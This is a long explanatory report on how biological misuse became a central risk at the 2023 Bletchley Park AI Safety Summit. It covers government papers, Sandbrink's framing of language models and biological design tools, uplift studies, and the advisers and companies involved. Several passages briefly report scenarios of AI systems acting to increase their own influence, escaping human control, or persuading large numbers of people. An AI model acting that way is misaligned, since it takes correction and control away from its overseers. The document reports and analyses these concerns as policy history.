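# Biological misuse as a headline risk at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

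## The summit, its vocabulary and what was known about AI and biology in 2023

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the plan on 7 June 2023, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The month before, he had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, in Downing Street. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened formal preparations in early September. Two of Sunak's representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and the companies.

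Officials planned for about 100 participants, according to the UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts actual attendance at about 150. The official list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 foreign governments, among them China's, as well as the large AI developers, seven multilateral bodies and several dozen universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that US Vice-President Kamala Harris and Elon Musk attended. Presidents Biden and Macron did not attend, according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* (2023). *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that most of the civil society groups that had come to London for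 the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead.

The first day consisted mainly of roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments and scientists should do about them. The first roundtable on the programme covered misuse, including "risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity". On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

These are the documents and events that matter most for the biological question:

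- 7 June 2023: Sunak announces the summit.
- June 2023: Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at Oxford, publishes a paper on AI and biological misuse.
- 24 August: the government names the venue, in a release that Bletchley Park (2023) carried on its own site.
- 25 September: the government publishes its introductory paper, with misuse and loss of control as the two risks in focus. The date comes from the landing page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).
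- 16 October: the government releases the two-day programme, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- 25 October: the date the government gives for its discussion paper on frontier AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* presents it with two companions, a security assessment that draws partly on intelligence and a foresight paper from the Government Office for Science.
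- 26 October: Sunak gives a speech on the risks and benefits of AI.
- 27 October: seven companies publish their safety policies.
- 1 November: 28 countries and the European Union agree a joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- 2 November: governments and companies agree a plan for testing new models, and Britain presents its new AI Safety Institute.
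- 9 February 2024: the Institute publishes its approach to testing, by the date that UK AISI gives.
- February 2025: the Institute becomes the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative, so a model can stop qualifying when better ones appear. In October 2023 it covered mainly large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper of 25 October, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

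This definition excluded some of the AI systems that matter most to biologists, because they do a single kind of task and are not general-purpose. Officials therefore made an exception. Their diagram of the summit's scope included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, and the only example they gave was AI models for bioengineering.

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The summit papers focused mainly on misuse by non-state actors, meaning terrorists, criminals and others who do not act for a government. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. The discussion paper said this could happen if people handed over more and more important decisions until taking them back became impractical, or if the systems themselves acted to increase their influence. It added that many experts consider loss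 of control very unlikely. The two risks overlap because a malicious person could instruct a system to work against human control.

Dual-use science is research or knowledge that has beneficial uses but could also contribute to weapons. It includes much of what vaccine researchers learn in their training. This makes biological misuse difficult for AI developers to address, because a model that refused every question with a conceivable harmful use would be of little help to the life sciences.

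### Sandbrink's two kinds of tool

Officials took one of their main biological terms from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Sandbrink wrote it at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine, with doctoral funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. He argued that people were discussing two quite different technologies as if they posed a single risk.

One was the language model, which gives access to existing knowledge and is likely to increase the number of people who could cause harm. Sandbrink pointed out that, unlike a search engine, a chatbot combines many sources, explains things at a beginner's level and raises matters the user would not have known to ask about. It might also help with planning and with troubleshooting experiments. He thought such systems might eventually direct laboratory robots and carry out parts of a scientific project on their own,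 so that a few people could attempt work that once needed a large team. He counted the difficulty of keeping large teams secret among the obstacles that had held back past weapons programmes.

The other technology was the biological design tool, a term Sandbrink introduced for AI systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological material. In 2023, using one well took expertise. Such tools would likely make harm more severe, because people who were already capable could use them to do something worse than nature or earlier science allowed. Sandbrink thought states might also be tempted by biological weapons, which governments had historically found too unpredictable to be useful, because better design might make them more predictable.

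Without language models or design tools, only a few actors can do large-scale biological harm. Language models alone would let more people do harm on that scale, and design tools alone would let the few do greater harm. With both, more people could do that greater harm, and Sandbrink singled out this interaction as crucial to watch.

The distinction affects policy. Controls on access might work for the largest language models, because a small number of companies train them and the people they would help most are the least able to get round a restriction. Design tools come from many laboratories, often academic ones, which frequently publish them for anyone to download. Skilled users would have legitimate access anyway, or could find it. Sandbrink looked more to intelligence work, policing and international norms for these users, and wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA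 for both groups. The supply of specialised tools has since grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

Sandbrink thought the distinction between language models and biological design tools could blur. Language models tuned on biological data might become the best design tools, and design tools accurate enough to need no laboratory checking would lower barriers to misuse as well as raise the ceiling of possible harm. He sorted the possible risks, and so told researchers what they would have to test, but he did not measure them. In the June version he called for "urgent and substantial action" on language models, whereas in a later revision, which refers to the American executive order on AI of autumn 2023, he described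 the risks as "still largely speculative". In both versions he treats terrorism with a specially designed pathogen as improbable, since few people want such a thing and making it would take skill, time and money.

### Tacit knowledge

The main reason to doubt that a chatbot could do much for a would-be attacker is that laboratory work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A beginner can follow a bread recipe exactly and still bake a dense loaf, because it is hard to describe in writing how the dough should feel. If a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops attackers, better written advice would not remove that barrier, however accurate it was.

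The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives the argument some support. The cult had a trained virologist and, for one of its biological projects, the relevant written protocols, but it still failed in the laboratory. Sandbrink, however, suggested that the virologist might have succeeded with an assistant to tailor the instructions and help him find his mistakes.

Which reading is right depends on what kind of tacit knowledge was missing. Sandbrink divided it into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and a text-based assistant would leave it largely unchanged. "Weak" tacit knowledge covers small adjustments to a procedure that nobody wrote down but that a person could explain if asked. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields, so no single person has all of it. An AI system might supply a good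 part of the last two. Sandbrink also warned that, regardless of how good the advice is, more people will attempt a laboratory feat if they come to believe it is within reach, and one may succeed.

Some experts reject the premise altogether. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create false security. As part of their case, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This example counts against any claim that amateurs always fail at demanding practical work, but it concerns chemistry and, like Aum's failure, it is a single case. Neither case can settle how much written advice helps an ordinary novice, because that requires observing novices at work.

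### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as web search. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, describes tests of what bad actors could do with AI "compared to the use of existing tools such as internet search".

An invented example shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose the task is to measure the acidity of household vinegar by titration, a standard school chemistry exercise. Researchers first ask a model 100 written questions about titration, and it answers 90 correctly. They then randomly assign 200 people who have never done the exercise to two groups of 100. One group can use web search and the model, and the other can use only web search. In the group with the model, 60 people get an acceptable measurement.

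So far nobody knows the uplift. The 90 correct answers describe the model, and the 60 successes describe people with a model, some of whom would have managed without it. Everything turns on the second group:

| Successes with web search alone | Successes with the model as well | Uplift, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | +40 | +28 to +52 |
| 55 of 100 | 60 of 100 | +5 | −9 to +19 |
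| 65 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −5 | −18 to +8 |

The model scores 90 in every row. In the top row it helps a great deal. In the middle row the web already contained nearly everything a beginner needed, and in the bottom row the model may have hindered people, perhaps by giving them confidence in a wrong step. Without the web-only group, a researcher would report 60% success in all three cases and could not tell them apart.

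The last column gives the range of true effects compatible with the result, allowing for chance in how people were assigned to groups. With 100 people in each group, a gain of five points cannot be distinguished from no gain. Each group would need roughly 750 people for the range to exclude zero. Real studies are usually much smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists about 16 such experiments and found a median of 110 participants. A small study that finds no uplift therefore does not rule it out.

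Cheating can also shrink the measured uplift. If 20 people in the top row's web-only group had secretly used a chatbot and done as well as the group that was given one, the web-only group would have scored about 28 instead of 20, and the measured uplift would have fallen from 40 points to 32. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, list this sort of contamination among the standard threats to such trials. They also found that organisations define "uplift" differently. RAND, an American research institute, has used it to mean any improvement in human performance from AI, the British institute to mean help for bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, to mean the difference between one model version and the next. A new model could show a lot of uplift in OpenAI's sense and none over a search engine.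 Paskov and colleagues call "uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these experiments find no improvement.

The gap between a model's answers and a person's results remained in models released after 2023. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that by early 2025 an OpenAI model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was still unclear what this meant for a novice in a laboratory.

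In autumn 2023 there was even less evidence. The best-known demonstration was a one-hour classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemic agents. Sandbrink noted that no second group had been asked to look for the same information online. The government's discussion paper said it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything to tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for those tools. Researchers at RAND had begun such a comparison, but CSIS reported after the summit that they had not finished it when the delegates met.

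## The September 2023 paper that paired biological attack with loss of control

British officials first mentioned biological risk alongside the dangers of very advanced AI in March 2023, in a single sentence deep in a document about regulation. They published the summit's introductory paper six months later.

### From the March white paper to the September introduction

That document was the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) that ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March. Near the beginning, officials illustrated the risks of AI with six invented cases, none of which involved biology. Someone makes a fake pornographic video that damages a person's reputation. A chatbot recommends a dangerous activity it found online, and the user gets hurt. A lender's software offers people different terms because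 of their race or gender. The other three concern home devices that collect intimate data, disinformation that weakens trust in democracy, and hackers who run phishing campaigns with little technical skill.

Biology comes up much later, in a box about why the government needed a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy. Officials wrote that the team could watch for "high impact but low probability" risks. Their two examples were existential risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system about as capable as people at most mental tasks, and "AI biosecurity risks", which they did not explain. In the same box, they argued that a policy friendly to innovation has to tolerate some risk, so the government needed a way to decide which risks deserved action. A researcher quoted by CSER, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called it "encouraging"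 that the team would cover these two risks.

The joint statement from Sunak's 24 May meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then made no mention of biological weapons. According to the statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and "national security" could have included biological weapons. Within two weeks Matt Clifford, one of the government's advisers, said on television that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons, as The Irish Times reported in *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

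On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. They were general aims, such as a shared understanding of the risks and more joint research, and none referred to a particular danger. In the accompanying text, officials gave only one example of the risks they meant, "the proliferation of access to information which could undermine biosecurity", and did not mention loss of control. On 15 September the law firm Akin told its clients in its *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that the summit would probably concentrate on risks to human life, especially biohazards and bioweapons. Ministers repeated the biosecurity example almost word for word on 19 September, in the written statement published as the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

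The public description of the summit came to include loss of control only afterwards. On 22 September the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations General Assembly that the summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). Three days later officials published the introduction, with misuse and loss of control as the two categories in focus.

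Officials had changed their wording in two ways since March. They had replaced "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" with "loss of control", which describes a way things could go wrong without assuming that technology or an existential outcome. They had also dropped the words "low probability". In the introduction they described the summit's subject as harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier", but this phrase refers to where the harms would arise, and officials did not estimate how likely they were.

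### Two categories of different kinds

In the introduction, the UK government defined misuse mainly through examples, such as "new AI capabilities" helping someone to carry out a biological attack or a cyber-attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. It added that the result could include loss of life. The government gave loss of control a single sentence, about advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". That sentence contains no example, explanation of how people might lose control or description of the consequences.

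The September paper therefore placed biological attack a level below loss of control. The March white paper had given both as examples in the same sentence. In September, loss of control became a category, while biological attack became one of several examples in the other category, alongside cyber-attack. The government made this change just as biological risk was becoming the best-known part of the summit. The Guardian's print headline that morning, "No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation", included neither cyber-attack nor loss of control.

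The same epidemic could fall into either category, depending on whether a terrorist used an AI system to help cause it or the system acted beyond anyone's control. A developer can try to limit misuse by refusing certain requests or checking who is asking, but neither precaution would help much against a system that had stopped following instructions.

The description of the biological danger also grew broader between 4 and 25 September. The first version was about access to information, the risk that Sandbrink associated with language models. That risk depends on chatbots helping an attacker more than web search does, which the evidence of 2023 could not settle. The second version was about any "new AI capabilities" that help an attacker, including help with information, design, planning and troubleshooting, so someone could accept it while doubting the first. Officials did not say why they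 had changed the wording.

Officials left the two categories unchanged after that. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which appears to be an earlier copy of the web version that officials updated on 31 October, has the same wording for both categories, apart from a word typed twice. The later version has a revised definition of AI and a note about extra events before the summit.

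### Why a few narrow systems came within the scope

Officials gave two reasons for making an exception for "specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities. They could not tell how general or narrow the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general systems that use narrow ones as tools, such as a chatbot that runs a specialised program for a user.

Neither reason refers to biology. The best evidence that biological design tools prompted the exception is the diagram of the summit's scope, which gives bioengineering models as its only example. Sandbrink had published his account of design tools three months earlier, so officials could have known of the idea. Their second reason also fits his concern about language models and design tools being used together.

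Other evidence suggests that worry about specialised biological AI was not the main reason for widening the summit's scope. On 4 September, when officials had room for only one example, they chose access to information, which a language model provides without any design tool. A month later, in the opening of its discussion paper, the UK government set aside "powerful narrow AI systems" because of the paper's limited focus. It named AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as one of these systems. This exclusion is weak evidence, because AlphaFold does not design new proteins and the government may have limited the paper's coverage for practical reasons.

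Officials most likely had biological design tools in mind as their example, and perhaps were persuaded by it, but wanted a more general exception. Their published reasons would have justified that exception even if nobody had ever built such a tool.

### Explanations for the choice

Officials published one reason for concentrating on these two risks, which was that other bodies were already dealing with misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, and the summit should complement that work without duplicating it. They cited the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, among others abroad, and the March white paper at home. Most of the dangers listed at the start of the white paper were therefore left to the arrangements it set out, while the summit took up the two "low probability" examples from its later pages. Critics objected to this division.

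The aim of avoiding duplication with other forums explains the topics officials excluded better than the ones they included. Biological weapons also had an international forum, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, whose member states had held a review conference in Geneva in December 2022. Officials could have sent the biological question there, and their decision not to suggests they saw something new in AI's role. The explanation of what that was is not in the paper's introduction.

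#### Talks with technology executives

Stacey and Milmo (2023) gave the fullest contemporary account in *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation*, published in the Guardian on 25 September. They wrote that some people around Sunak feared AI would soon be able to help individuals make biological weapons, or to escape human control. Officials had become more worried after recent discussions with senior technology executives. One person briefed on the preparations told them that warning about frontier AI was the point of the summit and Downing Street's main concern.

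Documents support some of this. The joint statement of 24 May confirms that Sunak discussed existential threats with three chief executives. In the introduction, officials acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI built on definitions used by "various civil society and corporate actors". *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, traces much of the summit's focus to one paper of July 2023, whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. These sources are good evidence that the companies influenced the summit's vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that executives brought up biology. That claim rests for now on what unnamed people told two reporters. Executives were also not the government's only source of advice. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) drew on more than 50 experts for work it carried out between April and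 September.

#### The 40,000 molecules

Stacey and Milmo also wrote that recent developments in AI models had alarmed officials, citing a 2022 experiment in which an AI tool took six hours to suggest 40,000 potentially lethal molecules. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software searches for new medicines, ran the experiment. Its scientists normally used predictions of toxicity to avoid harmful compounds. After an invitation to a security conference made them think about misuse, they had the software look for toxic compounds instead. They ran it overnight on a 2015 Mac with openly available data, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The results included known chemical weapons and many new substances.

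The result was striking, but it fits the government's argument badly, partly because the molecules were chemicals, not living organisms. They could not spread from person to person, which is what makes some biological weapons so frightening. The word "biochemical" may have helped to obscure this difference. King's College London, one of whose researchers co-wrote the study, used the word in the title of its press release, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

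The molecules also existed only as computer predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design, notes that nobody made or tested any of them. It concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can turn this kind of software to a harmful purpose, but not how poisonous the molecules were. An attacker would still have had to choose among tens of thousands of candidates, make one and find a way to use it.

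The software was a specialised tool that ran on an old personal computer, not frontier AI. The scientists published their work in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The study was a better reason for officials to include narrow systems than to worry about chatbots, but it is uncertain whether it influenced them. The reporters mentioned it directly after their sentence about officials' alarm but did not quote any official who cited it, and neither the 4 September objectives nor the introduction refers to it.

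#### What other governments could agree to

Another explanation is that officials expected countries with very different political systems to agree most easily about non-state actors. Every government has reason to fear terrorists with biological weapons, and a joint warning about them does not require any government to admit to a weapons programme, accept inspections or change how it treats its own citizens. That was a considerable advantage for a summit that would include both the United States and China. Stacey and Milmo reported that British officials were touring the world to build support for a joint statement about "rogue actors" who might use AI to kill on a large scale.

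The wording of the government's papers fits this explanation. Ministers had promised in a June strategy on biological threats to stop both "state and non-state actors" from developing biological weapons, but officials wrote in the summit introduction only of combating misuse "by non-state actors". A parliamentary exchange from before the summit, the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, is more telling. The questioner asked whether any framework developed at the summit would take account of the Chinese state's activity in genomics. The government declined to discuss national security assessments and replied that the summit would consider issues such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, including misuse by non-state actors.

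The focus on non-state actors also had a technical reason. States can hire trained biologists, whereas a small group without expertise has more to gain from a knowledgeable chatbot. Either technical or diplomatic concerns alone could have led officials to choose this wording. The explanation that they chose it because it was easy to agree on is plausible and consistent with the record, but no published paper states it.

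#### The Biological Security Strategy

The June strategy may be a separate source. Dowden (2023) announced it to Parliament in *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023* on 12 June, five days after Sunak announced the summit. He said it would prepare the country for pandemics, strengthen its defences against biological weapons and reduce the risk of accidents.

The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) has several links to the summit. Dowden wrote the strategy's foreword and three months later described the summit to the United Nations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was organising the summit, was also responsible for the strategy's goal of making Britain a leader in "responsible innovation". The wording overlaps too. In the strategy, officials wrote that the "proliferation of information online" and the growing number of skilled researchers had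 blurred the line between beneficial and harmful research. On 4 September they wrote of the "proliferation of access to information which could undermine biosecurity". The resemblance is close but could be a coincidence, since the phrase is common among people who work on weapons.

The strategy also helps to explain why ministers would have taken a biological example seriously. It repeated a judgement from the government's main review of security and defence that a terrorist group would probably carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. That forecast covers four kinds of weapon and attacks of any size, so it does not contradict the white paper's description of AI biosecurity risks as improbable. But it means officials were already planning for terrorists with unconventional weapons before anyone asked what AI might add to the threat.

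The strategy contains little about AI, and its paragraph on deliberate misuse does not mention it. In a later passage, officials wrote that biology was converging with robotics, machine learning and AI, and that this was creating "cyberbiosecurity" risk, a term for weaknesses that appear where biological work depends on computers. They cited articles from 2018 and 2019, well before people were worrying about chatbots. Elsewhere they treated AI mainly as an opportunity. They counted 18 potential medicines in clinical trials from companies built around AI, up from none in 2020, and they presented AlphaFold as a success, noting that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts before releasing it. These passages gave readers in June little reason to expect that AI-assisted biological attack would soon be a leading subject of a world summit.

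The strategy is therefore good evidence that the government cared about biological attack, but not of why it connected such attacks with frontier AI. Neither the September objectives nor the introduction mentions the strategy.

#### The line in the white paper

The white paper's sentence about artificial general intelligence and biosecurity came eight weeks before Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives, and well before the strategy and the July paper on frontier AI. None of those can have given officials the idea of naming the two risks together, although each may have made it seem more urgent. Only the molecule study came early enough to have given them the idea, and it had nothing to do with artificial general intelligence.

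The white paper also led to the central risk team, for which officials had used the two risks as examples. In the statement of 19 September, ministers told Parliament that the department had now set up the team. The department had been treating the two risks as a pair since the spring, so officials drafting the introduction that month did not need a new theory of which AI dangers mattered most.

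## The advisers, research groups and companies that pressed the biological risk

British officials had paired AI biosecurity with artificial general intelligence before most of the summit's advisers took up their posts. The advisers and their contacts could still have affected how prominent biology became between March and September 2023, and several of them spoke publicly about the biological risk. There is plenty of evidence about who spoke publicly and who had access to ministers, but much less about whether anyone changed an official's mind.

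Evidence of influence would have to show that a minister or official gave biology more weight because of what a particular person had told them. Campaigning or being consulted is not enough, because the government can ignore both campaigns and expert advice.

### Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black

Matt Clifford had the best access to Sunak of anyone who publicly raised the biological risk. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology businesses, and in 2022 he became chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. According to *Matt Clifford*, an Observer profile (Clarke, 2025), Reid Hoffman, an American investor on OpenAI's board, showed him an early version of ChatGPT that summer. Clifford asked whether any governments had seen it. None had, and he later brokered a meeting between OpenAI's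 chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sunak, who was soon to become prime minister.

By June 2023 Clifford was advising Sunak on the new Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a TalkTV interview reported by newspapers on 5 June, he called even the short-term risks of AI "pretty scary". He said, "You can use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons" (Institution of Engineering and Technology, *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*), and added in the same sentence that people could use AI to launch large cyber-attacks.

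The headlines changed this claim. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser*, for example, suggests that AI itself would do the killing. In the passage Verdict quoted, Clifford was talking about biological weapons and cyber-attacks, which he said could kill many people, though not everyone. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at "zero". In the terms the government adopted that September, he was mostly describing misuse, but a reader of the headline would have thought of loss of control. He gave some grounds for the confusion by also warning in the interview, as The Irish Times reported, of powerful systems that people could struggle to control.

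Clifford later said that the headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views. IET reported this correction but no retraction of his remark about recipes. That remark is ambiguous because a "recipe" could mean an untested idea from a computer or instructions that work. Only working instructions would be much use to an attacker, and in June 2023 nobody had good evidence that a chatbot could give a novice more of those than web search could.

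He was more careful after the summit. On 8 November, two days before he left his post, he told MPs that the risk from current models was "relatively low", and that whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from beginning to end was one of several "open questions" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). This is compatible with what he said in his June interview, because a model could suggest a recipe and still be little help with an attack. But someone who had seen only the interview would probably have been more worried than the MPs were.

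His argument to the MPs did not depend on current models being dangerous. He said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, its best model, and that he expected models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had so far produced more capable models, but even their developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do in a particular field. Companies would then offer it to almost anyone. He thought governments had to help with testing because companies did not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to do it alone.

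Clifford's argument is a reasonable case for testing new models before their release, but it would apply to any dangerous ability and does not show that the danger is biological. To show that, he would have needed a reason to think that a more knowledgeable model gives people the practical ability to use its knowledge. Sceptics who stress tacit knowledge doubt that it does.

When the UK government appointed Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's other representative, it described him as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and a former deputy national security adviser. He had also been Britain's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. The government asked both representatives to rally countries, companies and experts behind a shared approach to AI risks, so Black helped decide which risks other governments would agree to discuss. Neither his posts nor his stated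 task shows that he pressed for the summit to address biological misuse, though his security background makes it likely that he knew about biological weapons.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair the Taskforce in June 2023. He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was unusually direct access for the head of a new team. His main written statement about biology was in a progress report published on 7 September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), where he wrote that an AI system "more capable at modelling biology could escalate biosecurity threats", just after a similar sentence about software and cybersecurity. He gave no evidence for either claim, but used both to argue that the government needed its own testing team because companies would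 otherwise be "marking their own homework".

The phrase "modelling biology" suggests a biological design tool more than a chatbot. Three days earlier, ministers had given access to information as their example of the danger, which suggests a chatbot. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) second progress report, published on 30 October, Hogarth changed "modelling" to "advancing", which could cover either kind of system. Such small changes may mean nothing, but at the least, the government had not settled on one account of how AI would add to the biological threat.

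The Taskforce announced seven initial members of its advisory board:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist at the University of Montreal
- Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency
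- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, as vice-chair

None of them had a post in biosecurity. Hogarth wrote that Stokes-Lampard was there to speak about the use of AI in medicine. The three security officials probably knew something about biological threats, since their jobs covered all of national security, and they may have had access to intelligence that the rest of the board did not.

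The staff also came mainly from AI research. When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one specialist in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. Hogarth measured the team's progress by its combined years of experience in the field, which he put at 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. He gave no figure for biology in either report and named no biosecurity specialist among the staff.

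The Taskforce got that expertise from outside. Its first report named Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton of RAND as collaborators. Mouton led the RAND study that compared language models with web search. On 18 October the government announced contracts with three more organisations, in a notice reprinted as North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). They were Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy in the physical and life sciences; Advai, a British firm that looks for weaknesses in AI systems; and Faculty, a British AI company. Faculty would examine how far language models could improve the abilities of "a novice bad actor", according to the trade site CFOtech UK.

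By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners. On the web page for his second report, Hogarth (2023) listed biosecurity first among their fields, ahead of cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. But Gryphon was the only partner that specialised in the life sciences. Most of the others worked on AI safety, software or computer security.

Ministers used biosecurity as their only example of a risk on 4 September, three days before the Taskforce announced its work with RAND and six weeks before the Gryphon contract. The contractors could have advised officials informally before then, but they probably did not put biology on the agenda. The government seems to have hired them to study a danger it had already chosen. The Faculty contract was a sensible response to the weakness in the evidence, since it covered how much a model helps a novice as well as what information the model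 can provide.

### Companies with access to Downing Street

Henry de Zoete also brought AI companies to the government. He had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley and joined Downing Street in 2022, according to Dunn (2026), whose New Statesman investigation, *The silent coup*, relies heavily on unnamed officials. He told Simon Case, then Britain's most senior civil servant, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone to the White House to warn that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the Prime Minister's own voice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI was an existential threat.

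Dunn also describes a meeting between Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Alex Burghart, a minister, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Officials had at first worried about chatbots launching nuclear weapons. Hinton saw that as a risk too, but he was more worried that a superintelligent system could persuade large numbers of people to do what it wanted.

Dunn's account of these conversations does not mention biological weapons. The executives clearly had access to the government, and they seem to have used it to warn about advanced AI in general. The joint statement from their May meeting with Sunak did not mention biology either, so the Guardian's report remains the best evidence that they discussed biological risk privately.

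Anthropic was the company that pressed the biological risk hardest in public. On 25 July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that current models could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological attack, although incompletely and unreliably. He thought models might be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years. He said his company had reached this view after months of work with biosecurity experts. British officials could have known about the testimony when they broadened their own description of the danger in September, but the timing is not evidence that it influenced them.

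In June the companies promised the Taskforce early or deeper access to their models. The Taskforce could not test frontier AI properly without that access, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with the businesses whose claims it was meant to check.

Whether they gained from warning about danger is disputed. Critics said that such warnings distracted people from existing harms and would lead to rules that only large companies could afford to follow. The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) said that developers need people to see their models as powerful in order to attract investment, and that this was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. The passage was about predictions of artificial general intelligence, but the same incentive could apply to a claim that a chatbot knows enough to be dangerous.

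The companies did not all want the same thing. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, who led Meta's lobbying, had complained that the government's focus on safety was putting people off AI. Meta released many of its models for anyone to download, so it had more to lose from a debate about who should have access to dangerous capabilities.

### Who was consulted on the summit papers

Two of the papers that officials published in October list outside contributors, and these lists are the best record of formal consultation. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* has the longer list. The Government Office for Science worked on that paper from April to September, so it spoke to experts while other officials were choosing the summit's themes.

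It thanked 50 people by name and gave a post or employer for each. Fifteen worked for technology companies, seven of them at Google DeepMind. Another six had posts at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Most of the rest were academics in computer science, engineering, philosophy, law or social science.

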